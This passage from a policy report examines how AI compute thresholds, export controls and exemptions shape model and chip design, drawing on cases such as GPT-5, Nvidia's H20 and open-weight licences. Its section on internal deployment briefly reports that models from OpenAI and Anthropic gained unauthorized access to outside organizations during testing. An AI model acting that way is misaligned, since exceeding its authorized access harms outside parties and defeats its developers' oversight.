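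### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, five days after the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5's final training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's, released that February. Each full generation of GPT had previously used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. If regulation were the cause, we would expect compute to fall as a rule took effect, so this case needs a closer look.

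Epoch AI's explanation is that post-training had become a much better use of money. Previously, developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, the first large training run, as for post-training. Around September 2024, new methods appeared for training reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In Epoch AI's illustrative example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training could match one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the old post-training.

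OpenAI could in theory have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken many experiments on a slow, expensive model, along with post-training data it may not have had. OpenAI was also in a hurry because Anthropic's models were better at coding than its own. These are an outsider's inferences about OpenAI's motives, though they fit what else is known about its position.

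Chips were scarce too. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. Continuing the old trend would have meant a training run of about 10^27 FLOP, which he thought would occupy at least 200,000 chips, and probably more, for about three months. If OpenAI used 44% of its compute to serve customers, as another estimate suggests, that run would have taken over 70% of the rest.

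The timing casts some doubt on regulation as the cause. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, 11 months before the EU AI Act's duties applied. But the Act was already law when o1 came out, so the release date doesn't rule out early preparation by OpenAI.

The size of GPT-5 is better evidence. According to leaked figures cited by Transformer, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At a third of the chips' peak speed, that comes to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-5 would fall below the EU limit only if OpenAI had trained it with less than half the compute of GPT-4, which it finished training in 2022, and that is unlikely. The American figure of 10^26 is a more plausible stopping point, because GPT-4.5 may have exceeded it and GPT-5 may not have. But no American law used that figure when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, because the executive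 order was no longer in force and California's governor did not sign the state's law until late September.

The change was also no larger among the firms with the most to gain from avoiding the duties. OpenAI already had other models above the EU limit, so it would have avoided few extra duties by keeping one more below it. DeepSeek, whose main market is China, turned to the same kind of post-training within months. xAI, which sells in the same markets as OpenAI, did the opposite and spent what Epoch AI estimates was around $500 million training Grok 4.

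The case therefore gives the regulatory explanation almost no support. It also shows how looking only at final training runs could mislead a study. OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, much of it for experiments. The EU does not count experiments that contribute to a model only through what researchers learn from them, so a model's official compute total can fall while its developer uses more compute than ever.

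Epoch AI expected the decline to be temporary. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months, and at that rate it would grow from a hundredth of pre-training compute to match it in eight months. After that, scaling up post-training would be as expensive as scaling up pre-training. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. Josh You did not expect a new pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

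OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, including GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If their training compute exceeded GPT-4.5's, that would be further evidence that regulation did not cause the earlier dip, because the EU's duties still applied and the Commission had gained the power to enforce them in August. But OpenAI stopped disclosing training compute with GPT-4. Outsiders can estimate it from test scores, but these estimates are least reliable when better training methods raised the scores.

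### Chips designed just below a limit

American export controls on AI chips are the closest thing to a natural experiment because they set numerical limits, started on known dates and apply to only some countries.

In August 2022 the US government barred the chip designer Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 chips to China, as *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025) recounts. A general rule followed in October, restricting chips that reached both a limit on processing performance and a limit on how fast they exchange data with other chips. The performance score is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. The A100 scored 4,992, above the limit of 4,800, and exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the other limit. Nvidia then sold China the A800, which had the same score but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes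 per second. It also made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower data exchange.

The government closed this route in October 2023 by dropping the test of data exchange. It also added a limit on performance density, which *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) defines as the performance score divided by the chip's area. Nvidia responded with three more chips, designed mainly for export:

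| Chip | Nearest limit | Chip's figure | Distance below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Performance of 2,400 | 2,368 | 1.3% |
| L20 | Density of 3.2 | 3.14 | 1.9% |
| L2 | Performance of 1,600 | 1,544 | 3.5% |

The three chips are so close to three limits that their designs are hard to explain without the rule. Like DJI's 199-gram drone, each is a reduced version of a product that the same company sold elsewhere.

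The limits also did not restrict how fast the H20 could read its own memory. This speed is important because a chip generating answers for users often spends more time reading from memory than calculating. The H20 reads at about 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the standard H100. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* points out that the H20 is better than the H100 for some of this work, despite having a fraction of its processing performance.

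In April 2025 the government also blocked the H20 and a chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD. But in January 2026, new licensing reopened a route for sales of the more powerful H200, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Some researchers estimate that the policy would let China buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that its factories were expected to make that year.

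Nvidia's response shows that engineers can design precisely to a computing limit when enough money depends on it. Nvidia would have lost its Chinese sales of the chip if it had crossed the limit, whereas a developer that crosses 10^25 FLOP can still sell its model in the EU if it carries out the extra duties.

### Did scarcity make Chinese research more efficient?

Unlike Nvidia, Chinese AI developers faced scarcer and more expensive compute, with no limit on how much they could use. In the model of stopping at a limit, this is like adding a cost to every unit of size, which makes all projects smaller, whereas a compute threshold would affect only projects slightly above it. Evidence that scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient would therefore show what they can do when compute is short, but not that they would make the same effort to avoid legal duties.

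Chinese AI companies did face a shortage of advanced chips. David Feith, who supports the controls, notes that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to them their main constraint. DeepSeek also provides the most direct evidence of a change in design. In a 2025 paper on the hardware behind DeepSeek-V3, its engineers explain that they avoided one common way of splitting a model across chips during training because the H800's connections were too slow for it.

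But DeepSeek's skill at saving compute predates the export controls. Gregory Allen told Congress that some of its methods show the influence of High-Flyer, the investment firm it came from, which had already worked on optimizing heavy computation. He also rejected the conclusion that high-performance AI doesn't need large numbers of advanced chips.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) covers Chinese research more widely. It compares the number of Chinese and American AI papers that contain terms related to saving compute, such as model compression and memory efficiency. After the third quarter of 2022, the number grew faster in China than in the United States.

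This could have happened without any shift towards efficiency, because the study compares the number of efficiency papers in each country, not their share of all AI papers. If each country published 1,000 AI papers, 100 of them on efficiency, the two would start out equal. If China's total then doubled and America's grew by a fifth, with efficiency still a tenth of each, China would have 200 efficiency papers and the United States 120. The gap would have grown by 80 even though neither country's researchers had changed their priorities. Chinese AI research was growing very quickly at the time.

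Jin and colleagues also examined forks, which are personal copies of projects, on the code-sharing site GitHub. In the weeks around four American policy announcements, forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week in the Chinese group and 0.012 in the American group. Unlike the count of papers, this test includes a useful comparison with projects unrelated to language models.

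However, the researchers assigned each fork to China or the United States by the hour it was made, so they counted programmers in Paris or Delhi as Chinese or American. One of the four events, the CHIPS Act, was mainly a programme of subsidies. Another, the tightening of December 2, 2024, came less than four weeks before DeepSeek released V3, which gave programmers another good reason to copy code. Copying a project also shows interest in using open models, which is different from research on efficiency.

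### Studies with control groups

Better-designed studies test only whether export controls increase innovation in general. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a 2007 US rule on goods with both civilian and military uses. The draft rule listed 77 product categories, but officials removed 18 before it took effect. The researchers compared Chinese firms that had imported products still on the list with firms that had imported only the removed products.

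Firms that lost access to imports raised their research spending by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3% relative to the comparison firms. They patented more in fields related to the restricted products and in other fields. That looks more like additional research than redirection, since redirection should have reduced work elsewhere. Among Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods, the increase was concentrated in related patents, which more than quadrupled.

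The comparison is good but imperfect, because officials chose which products to remove partly by their military importance, and the Chinese government may have given more support to research on the products that mattered most to its armed forces.

Studies of the Entity List, which names foreign companies that American firms need a licence to supply, have reached different conclusions. Anwar, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Export controls and innovation performance*, matched listed Chinese firms with similar unlisted ones and found that listing stimulated innovation. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, also used matching but found no increase in research spending. Matching is difficult here because the US government often lists firms for being technologically advanced, and such firms may have few unlisted equivalents.

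Companies can also respond to scarcity by buying elsewhere. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) compared trade in restricted and unrestricted products from 2017 to 2024. American chip exports to China fell by 21% because of the controls, while exports of chip-making equipment from other countries rose by 66.2%. Taiwan was an exception, with lower exports of both. China seems to have invested in making its own chips as well as using imported ones sparingly. The study on mining hardware tested whether discarded cryptocurrency-mining chips could run AI models.

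None of these controlled studies measures how efficiently anyone trains AI models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also points out that Chinese owners have reasons to hide their largest systems, particularly if they contain smuggled chips. There is therefore strong evidence that the controls changed chips, fairly good evidence that they changed some of DeepSeek's engineering, and weak evidence that they moved Chinese research as a whole towards efficiency.

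### Whether the teacher counts

Distillation makes it harder to tell whether a model is below a compute limit, because the answer depends on which compute the law counts. Suppose a company uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a teacher model and another 5 × 10^24 to train a student from it. The student's total is half the EU limit if the teacher's compute is excluded and 3.5 times the limit if it is included.

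The EU counts the compute a teacher model uses to generate private text for the student, but not the compute used to train the teacher. If the teacher has 250 billion parameters and generates 4 trillion tokens, that adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the student's total to 7 × 10^24, still below the limit. If the teacher generates 12 trillion tokens and the company keeps only the best third, all 12 trillion count, and the total rises to 1.1 × 10^25, above the limit. Publicly available synthetic text doesn't count, because a developer may be unable to distinguish it from other public text.

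*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) would count the cost and compute of developing a teacher model toward the model distilled from it. Under its first principle, developers should count all the money and compute they use to develop a model, including discarded versions, because exempting any activity gives them a reason to move work into it. The two main exceptions are activities that only reduce risks to society, and open models or data that the developer obtained free from somebody else. A regulator might still count an open model that the same developer had released within the previous six months.

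Their other principles concern how to report and set limits:

- developers may use reasonable estimates;
- they must provide an itemized account that a regulator can audit;
- separate limits should apply to cost and compute;
- regulators should update the limits and the counting rules regularly.

A separate cost limit would matter because switching from human-written to model-written text greatly cuts the cost but raises the compute used from none to a lot.

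Casper and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3 as their example of misleading accounts because the training cost DeepSeek reported, under $6 million, left out R1, the reasoning model used as a teacher during post-training. The omission may not be large. DeepSeek later reported that turning V3 into the released version of R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours, or about 5% of the 2.788 million that V3 had needed. The version used as V3's teacher may have needed a similar amount.

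Counting the teacher's compute can greatly overstate a student's abilities, because a student doesn't acquire all of its teacher's. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and does not fully explain the progress of Chinese developers. If the company in the example also distilled a tiny model to run on phones, that model would inherit 3 × 10^25 FLOP and face the heaviest duties, however little it could do. Ignoring the teacher's compute, however, makes a capable student appear to have needed almost none. Testing the student directly would avoid both errors, but a regulator can do that only once the student exists.

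New York's law originally took a third approach. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, the version signed in December 2025 covered any model distilled from one that had exceeded both 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in compute costs. California's law does not address distillation. New York's final version covers the same models as California's, so New York apparently dropped the clause, which would prevent researchers from comparing developers under two counting rules.

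### When another company modifies a model

Under the EU's one-third rule, a company that retrains another company's model generally takes on legal duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the cutoff is 10^25 FLOP. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, the cutoff is a third of the legal threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

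The Commission reasons that a modification of this size should change a model significantly. It chose a proportion over a fixed number because retraining a large model on the same data takes more compute than retraining a small one. It also acknowledges that few modifications are currently large enough to qualify.

DeepSeek's figures suggest that the rule could miss important changes. R1 was much better than V3 at mathematics and other reasoning tasks, yet turning V3 into R1 took only about 5% as much chip time as training V3. If a different company had done that work, it would have been far below the one-third threshold. The European Commission describes the threshold as indicative and says it may change its approach as the technology develops.

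### Compute spent at use

Training compute thresholds also don't count the compute that a model uses after release. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the EU Act, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none imposes a duty based on that compute.

A model with 50 billion parameters uses about 5 × 10^13 FLOP to answer a question in 500 tokens. If it reasons for 20,000 tokens before answering, it uses 40 times as much. If it makes 100 such attempts and selects the best, it uses 4,000 times as much as in the first case and may solve problems it would otherwise fail. Its training compute is the same in all three cases, so its position relative to the legal threshold doesn't change.

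Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers directly might require only 10^24 in one that reasons at length and makes many attempts. A reduction that large is most plausible where the model can check its answers, for example by running a program's tests, and less plausible where the task depends on knowledge the smaller model never acquired.

Training compute is easier to regulate than inference compute because the developer is clearly responsible for it. Inference compute varies from one question to the next, and a customer or someone who has downloaded the model may choose how much to use. The EU counts inference compute only when it contributes to training, such as when a model generates private text that is used to train a later model.

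This gap could give developers a regulatory reason to shift compute from training models to running them, but they also have a strong commercial reason. Customers pay for the compute to run a model as they use it, while a developer has to finance training before it knows whether the model will sell. Chinese developers had a further reason while they could buy the H20, which was much better suited to running models than to training them.

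To separate these causes, a researcher would need figures for each developer's training, experiments and use, before and after a rule took effect. Public figures rarely cover all three. Regulators might not be able to supply reliable ones either. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the United States and Britain have no independent technical way to check the training compute that developers report.

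## Narrow, open-weight and composite AI systems

A developer whose model is far above a compute limit may still have lighter duties because of what the model can do or how the developer releases it. EU law imposes lighter duties on models that do only one task and on models that anyone can download. It also counts compute separately for each model, so it does not add up the compute of several models that work together. Models used only inside the company that built them may fall outside the law altogether, though lawyers disagree about when.

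### Models trained for one task

The European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained using more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. It makes an exception if the model can't competently perform a wide range of tasks.

One of the Commission's examples is a chess model trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. The model is outside the category because it produces moves instead of language and can only play chess. A transcription model trained with the same amount of compute produces text, but it is also outside the category because transcribing speech is all it does well. The Commission treats models that sharpen images, forecast the weather or compose songs the same way.

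Relabelling is harder here than for sound amplifiers or supplements, because the exemption depends on what the model can do. A company that renamed its chatbot a "legal assistant" would not qualify if the model could still write code and plan holidays, so it would have to train a narrower model.

There is no documented case of a developer narrowing a model to avoid the EU's duties, and developers mostly have a commercial incentive to build broader ones. In July 2025 the French company Mistral released Voxtral, which transcribes speech. Because Mistral built it on a general language model, it can also summarize a recording and answer questions about it. A customer who only wants transcripts may therefore end up with a general-purpose model.

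Narrow models can also do more than their developers intended. OpenAI trained Whisper to transcribe speech and translate it into English. In 2023 Peng and colleagues got it to translate English speech into other languages by changing its prompts, without further training. Whisper's range of tasks is still narrow, but a similar discovery could move another model into the general-purpose category.

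A developer might also broaden a model deliberately. Suppose it uses 10^24 FLOP to train a transcription model and another 5 × 10^22 to train it to hold a conversation. The Commission counts both stages together, so the result is a general-purpose model with 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP. If the first stage had used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the model would go straight from no general-purpose duties to the heaviest ones. If another company did the extra training, the one-third rule for modified models would be a poor guide, because the Commission wrote it for models that are already general-purpose.

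Deciding when a model has become versatile requires testing it. *AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Commission's research arm has proposed behavioural tests to decide a related question, whether a model has changed enough to count as new.

A narrow model can still be risky. Evo 2, an Arc Institute research model that generates DNA sequences, took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train. It probably falls outside the EU category because the Commission's list of outputs does not include DNA. The revoked American order, by contrast, was stricter on biological models than on general ones.

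### The open-source exemption

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. If the developer meets certain conditions, it doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. Under the same conditions, a developer outside the EU doesn't have to appoint a representative there. All these developers still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of their training data, because the parameters reveal little about the data or copyright compliance.

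The developer must publish the parameters, the model's architecture and information on how to use it. The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, and the developer can't charge for access. These are some of the Commission's rulings on particular terms:

| Licence term or business practice | Compatible with the exemption? |
|---|---|
| Users must credit the developer | Yes |
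| Proportionate limits on uses that endanger the public | Yes |
| Optional paid support or premium versions | Yes |
| Research or non-commercial use only | No |
| Separate licence above a certain number of users | No |
| Access only through the developer's paid or advertising-funded site | No |

An open model loses the exemption if it presents systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10^25 FLOP. Crossing that threshold therefore adds more duties for open models than for closed ones. The developer of a closed model already keeps documentation and adds only the systemic-risk duties, while the developer of an open model takes on both at once. If the law affects design, open models should bunch below 10^25 FLOP more than closed ones do.

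Open models released before the duties began in August 2025 provide a baseline. The formula for training compute gives about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP for Moonshot's Kimi K2, 4.4 × 10^24 for Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and 4.8 × 10^24 for Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model. DeepSeek-V3 is in the same range, at 3.3 × 10^24. None used half the limit, so their developers were probably not trying to stay just below it. All four developers are also Chinese companies that were short of advanced chips. A later cluster of open models at 9 × 10^24, with no similar cluster of closed ones, would be better evidence that developers were responding to the limit.

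Licences are easier to change than models, and some have changed. Alibaba required products with more than 100 million monthly users to get a separate licence for Qwen2.5 72B, but it released the Qwen3 models in April 2025 without that condition. The Commission ruled out such terms three months later, although the Act had already required a free and open licence. Alibaba also had a commercial reason, since DeepSeek had released its popular R1 model under a very permissive licence that January. Below 10^25 FLOP, the exemption saves a company some paperwork and the cost of a representative, which is a small benefit compared with gaining users.

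### What "open" models leave out

Many models that companies call open source would not meet the usual definition. In 2024 Liesenfeld and Dingemanse assessed more than 45 text and image generators on 14 aspects of openness, including training data, documentation and licensing. They found that many were "open weight" at best and developers often withheld information about training data.

Meta calls its Llama models open source, but they don't qualify for the EU's open-source exemption because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission to use them. Kimi K2's case is less clear-cut. Its licence requires very large commercial users to display the model's name, and the Commission allows developers to require credit but rejects restrictions that begin at a certain number of users.

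Restrictions can also disappear as other people reuse a model. Jewitt and colleagues (2025) traced licences from models on the sharing platform Hugging Face to software on GitHub. In about 35% of the cases where an application used a model, its developer had replaced restrictive terms with a more permissive licence. This is literal relabelling, though many of the developers may not have read the original terms.

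The EU exemption is less demanding than some definitions of open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition for software, expects detailed information about an AI model's training data. A developer can qualify under EU law while disclosing only a public summary of that data, which developers of closed models must also publish.

### Why companies release open models

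Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). This lag was slightly longer than in October 2025. The average gap on Epoch AI's capabilities index was 8 points, comparable to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

If the exemption gave open developers a large advantage, the gap between open and closed models should have narrowed after August 2025. It grew slightly instead, which suggests that the effect is small, though chips, money and research methods also influence the gap. A four-month lag gives regulators little time to learn from a closed model before a similar one can be downloaded, and that model may have been trained with too little compute to trigger the heaviest duties.

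Commercial motives explain much of the openness. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it can earn money when customers run its free models. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in 2024 that open models would keep the company from depending on a competitor's closed system, and that selling access to models was not its business. Customers also save money. *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that the company Lindy cut its AI running costs by about 95% by moving from Claude to DeepSeek-V4.

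National interests also favor open models. According to the same article, US export controls briefly took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline worldwide in June 2026, making European companies more interested in models they could run on their own hardware. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American open models partly because they could become global standards.

Lobbying over open-weight models reflects commercial interests. In July 2026, more than 30 companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, signed a letter warning that limits on these models would concentrate AI in too few hands (Mills 2026, *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules*). Nvidia sells chips to the people who run such models, and Microsoft rents them computers.

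### A hiring tool made from exempt parts

A composite AI system is several models and tools joined so that together they do what none does alone. Imagine that a software company makes a hiring assistant from these parts:

| Part | What it does | Why it has few or no duties by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Reads a request and decides on the steps | Small language model trained with 8 × 10^22 FLOP |
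| Specialist model | Scores how closely two texts match | Performs only one task |
| Tools | Sort a list and send emails | Ordinary software |

A manager asks the assistant to choose ten of 400 applicants to interview. The planner sends each application and the job advertisement to the specialist model for scoring. One tool then sorts the scores, and another emails the top ten. No part was built to choose employees, but the assistant now filters job applicants, which EU law classifies as a high-risk use.

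The AI Act can cover the assistant because it regulates systems as well as models. According to the European Commission, a model needs other components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The Act imposes no duties on most systems; when the Commission proposed the law, it estimated that about 85% would have none. High-risk systems have many, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and an assessment before sale. A recent amendment delayed these duties until December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, according to *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown.

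The company that sells the assistant under its own name is the system's provider and is responsible for the whole system. Developers of any general-purpose models inside it must still meet the duties that apply to those models. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* also describes this division. An employer could also be the provider if it assembled the same parts for its own use or repurposed a general office assistant to rank applicants.

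This division can shift when a model comes from abroad. The law firm Weil advises American developers who want to stay outside the Act to write contracts that exclude use in the EU. If the software company replaced its planner with a large American model under such a contract and sold the assistant in the EU anyway, it would break the contract. The Commission would also treat the company as the model's provider, so the company would have to document training it hadn't done.

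### How a composite system can avoid the rules

The seller's description of a system affects whether it counts as high-risk. Under the Commission's draft guidance, as Mayer Brown describes it, a product offered for almost any purpose is high-risk unless the seller excludes the high-risk uses. A company could rule out hiring in its instructions and change nothing else. If customers still used the product for hiring, the company would only have relabelled it.

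A company could also change what its system does. An assistant that scores or recommends applicants has a decisive role and is not exempt, but one that just shows a manager the relevant parts of each application may be exempt because it performs only a "preparatory task". Removing the scores would be a real change in design, and some applicants might prefer it. Companies that use this exception must register their systems, so researchers should eventually be able to count them, which they can't do with most exempt products.

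It is also unclear which components count as AI. Slaughter and May (2026), a law firm, finds that the guidance hasn't settled where AI ends and traditional software begins, especially for statistical tools. A company might replace the specialist model with a simpler formula and argue that the scores don't come from AI. That argument would be weak for this assistant because its planner would still be a language model.

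Whether combined models exceed a compute limit depends on how the developer joins them. If it merges the parameters of two models trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, the Commission adds their compute, and the merged model exceeds the 10^25 limit. If the two models stay separate and exchange messages, each remains below the limit. Developers can usually merge only models with the same architecture, so they often have to keep the models separate. The Commission could still designate one of the separate models as a systemic risk.

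### Do joined models perform better?

Experiments on ordinary tasks show that combining models and tools can improve results a great deal, but not always. In 2023 Schick and colleagues trained a 6.7-billion-parameter model to call tools such as a calculator. It solved 40% of a set of school maths problems, while GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and no tools, solved 14%.

Combining different models has a less consistent record. Wang and colleagues (2024) had six open models draft answers and improve on one another's drafts. In an AI-judged comparison with a reference model, the final answers won 65.1% of the time, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o. But Li and colleagues (2025) found that combining several answers from the best model beat a mixture of models by 6.6 percentage points on the same test. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making more attempts, which uses more compute after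 training.

Whether a team of AI agents outperforms a single agent also depends on the task. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the two across 180 arrangements. Centrally coordinated teams did about 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which they could split into separate parts. On planning tasks where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. The hiring assistant's work is more like the financial analysis, since the assistant can score each application separately.

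Combinations can also create risks that tests of the individual parts miss.

None of these studies shows that developers combine small models to avoid a legal limit. There are other reasons to divide the work. A cheap model can handle easy steps while an expensive one handles hard steps, and a calculator is more reliable than a language model at arithmetic. Dividing the work also doesn't always exempt a product from regulation. The FDA reviewed UpDoc's insulin app as a whole, even though its language model isn't involved in calculating doses.

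### Models used only inside a company

A developer can also use a model without selling it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. A company might keep a model in-house permanently to write software or help develop the next model.

A developer could also keep a teacher model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP private and sell a distilled student that falls below that threshold, since the teacher's training compute doesn't count towards the student's total. If the law doesn't cover the private teacher, the developer profits from a model above the threshold without systemic-risk duties for either model.

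The Commission's guidance makes this difficult. It treats a general-purpose model as on the market if internal processes that use it are essential to a product or service for others, or affect the rights of people in the EU. A teacher model seems essential to the student model it helped train, though the Commission doesn't give this example. Weil reads the guidance as leaving other internal models out of scope.

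Pistillo argues that the Act may reach further. The Act covers systems that a provider puts into service "for own use in the Union", and a developer's own model counts as placed on the market once it is part of such a system. It also covers organizations in the EU that use AI systems, and systems elsewhere whose output people use in the EU. These provisions would be easier to apply to an office in Dublin than to a team in California whose work never reaches Europe.

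The Act exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research, and Pistillo's argument depends on how broad that exemption is. He borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law between small, controlled laboratory experiments and product development. On that reading, the exemption could cover a model built only to study how models fail, but not one that helps build the company's next product. EU privacy law supports a broader exemption, because its concept of scientific research includes technological development and privately funded work.

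In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorized access to outside organizations during testing, according to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026). The paper adds that OpenAI's technical report gave an "internal-only research model" the broadest confirmed role in the company's incident. The Commission's AI Office judged both companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked for more information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

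Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports an unnamed Commission official as saying the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The article contrasts this with lawyer Barry Scannell's view that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Under the official's position, the Commission could act after an accident but would have little power to prevent one.

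California's law is clearer on this point because it requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their most advanced models internally. Illinois's law goes further by explicitly covering development as well as deployment, according to Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), but the main disclosure duties in both states still begin at deployment.

It is hard to tell whether any company keeps models private because of these laws. Outsiders may not know that a private model exists, and a company may hold one back because it is expensive to run, unfinished or unsafe to release.

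## Using regulatory categories to steer AI design

When rules redirect innovation, it is usually a side effect. Some researchers want to do it deliberately, by regulating safer kinds of AI systems more lightly so that developers have a reason to build them. The United States already tries something similar with pesticides and with software that advises doctors.

The argument for steering has five premises:

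- safety goes with some trait that a law can define;
- a regulator can verify the trait;
- the trait still goes with safety once firms design products to have it;
- the saving is large enough to change what firms build;
- buyers accept the safer product.

"BPA-free" was easy to define and verify, and buyers wanted it, but it was a poor guide to safety.

### Faster review for safer pesticides

Since the early 1990s the EPA has offered faster review to conventional pesticides that pose less risk than those already on sale. According to EPA's *Conventional Reduced Risk Pesticide Program*, the agency decides use by use whether a product qualifies, comparing it with the pesticides registered for the same crop or site. The company submits a written case covering health, the environment and pest resistance, and usually also presents it to a committee, which votes at the end of the meeting.

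The first two premises hold fairly well here. "Reduced risk" is a judgement about several traits, but every new pesticide needs toxicity studies anyway, so the agency has evidence to base that judgement on.

The time saved has varied widely. The table gives review times for a new active ingredient. The first two rows come from a 2014 audit by the EPA Office of Inspector General, *Impact of EPA's Conventional Reduced Risk Pesticide Program Is Declining*, and the last comes from the U.S. Code (2022).

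| | Ordinary | Reduced risk | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2004, average | 38 months | 14 months | 24 months |
| 2014, legal deadline for food uses | 24 months | 18 months | 6 months |
| 2022 law, legal deadline for food uses | 36 months | 27 months | 9 months |

By 2014 the EPA had approved 56 new reduced-risk pesticides and 727 further uses. Approvals of new reduced-risk pesticides peaked at seven in 2000. After a 2004 law introduced fees and deadlines for all pesticides, these approvals fell by 71%, and approvals of new uses fell by 72%.

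The auditors blamed the fees and the smaller time saving, which would suggest that companies respond to the size of the reward, but there are other explanations. An industry representative supplied the figures of 38 and 14 months. The EPA put the earlier reduced-risk average at 24 months instead of 14, which would reduce the original saving from 24 months to 14. The agency also pointed out that the standard gets harder to meet, because each new product has to compare well with the reduced-risk products already approved for that crop. The audit did not check whether approvals of ordinary pesticides had fallen too.

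The share of farm treatments that used reduced-risk products rose from about 3% in 1998 to 22% in 2012. Glyphosate accounted for roughly three-quarters of these reduced-risk treatments, and an insecticide that engineered maize and cotton produce themselves accounted for another 20%. All other reduced-risk products together made up about 1% of all farm treatments. Glyphosate had been on sale since the 1970s, and it spread because companies bred crops to tolerate it. Heavy use then produced resistant weeds, and many farmers went back to using older herbicides alongside it. A product that a regulator assesses as the safer choice can therefore become less safe once it is widely used.

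The auditors recommended lower fees, and the 2022 law charges $899,464 for a reduced-risk food-use ingredient instead of $1,079,356. But for a pesticide that would earn $20 million a year, selling nine months earlier is worth $15 million, over 80 times the saving in fees.

Companies may not get those nine months. According to EPA's *FY 2025 Pesticide Registration Improvement Act (PRIA) Annual Report* (2026), the eight applications of this kind that the agency completed that year took an average of 1,509 days, against an allotted 548. The agency completed no ordinary applications that year, so there is no way to tell whether the faster route still saved time.

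Companies still apply for reduced-risk status. EPA's *Number of PRIA Actions Pending as of the End of FY 2023* (2024) lists 39 pending reduced-risk decisions on new food-use ingredients and 20 ordinary ones. Two years later the figures were 39 and 26. The EPA did not refuse any requests for reduced-risk status in fiscal 2025. Either companies apply only when they are confident of approval, or the standard has become easy for modern pesticides to meet.

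None of these figures shows that companies designed different chemicals. The earliest entry in EPA's *Reduced Risk/Organophosphate Alternative Decisions for Conventional Pesticides* (2008) is a termite bait from Dow, an alternative to soaking the soil around a house with insecticide. The agency granted it reduced-risk status in March 1994. Pesticides take many years to develop, so a programme that began in 1992 is very unlikely to have prompted Dow to create the bait, though it may have brought the product to market sooner.

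### Decision software that a clinician can check

A 2016 American law removed some medical software from the definition of a device. FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 29, 2026) sets out four conditions for this exclusion. The software must not analyze medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work from ordinary medical information, and it must support a health professional's decision without directing it. The professional must also be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify.

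The FDA recommends that developers meet the last condition by telling the professional in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, what data they used and what patient information is missing. This applies even to complex or proprietary software. The agency excludes urgent decisions, because a doctor would have no time to check.

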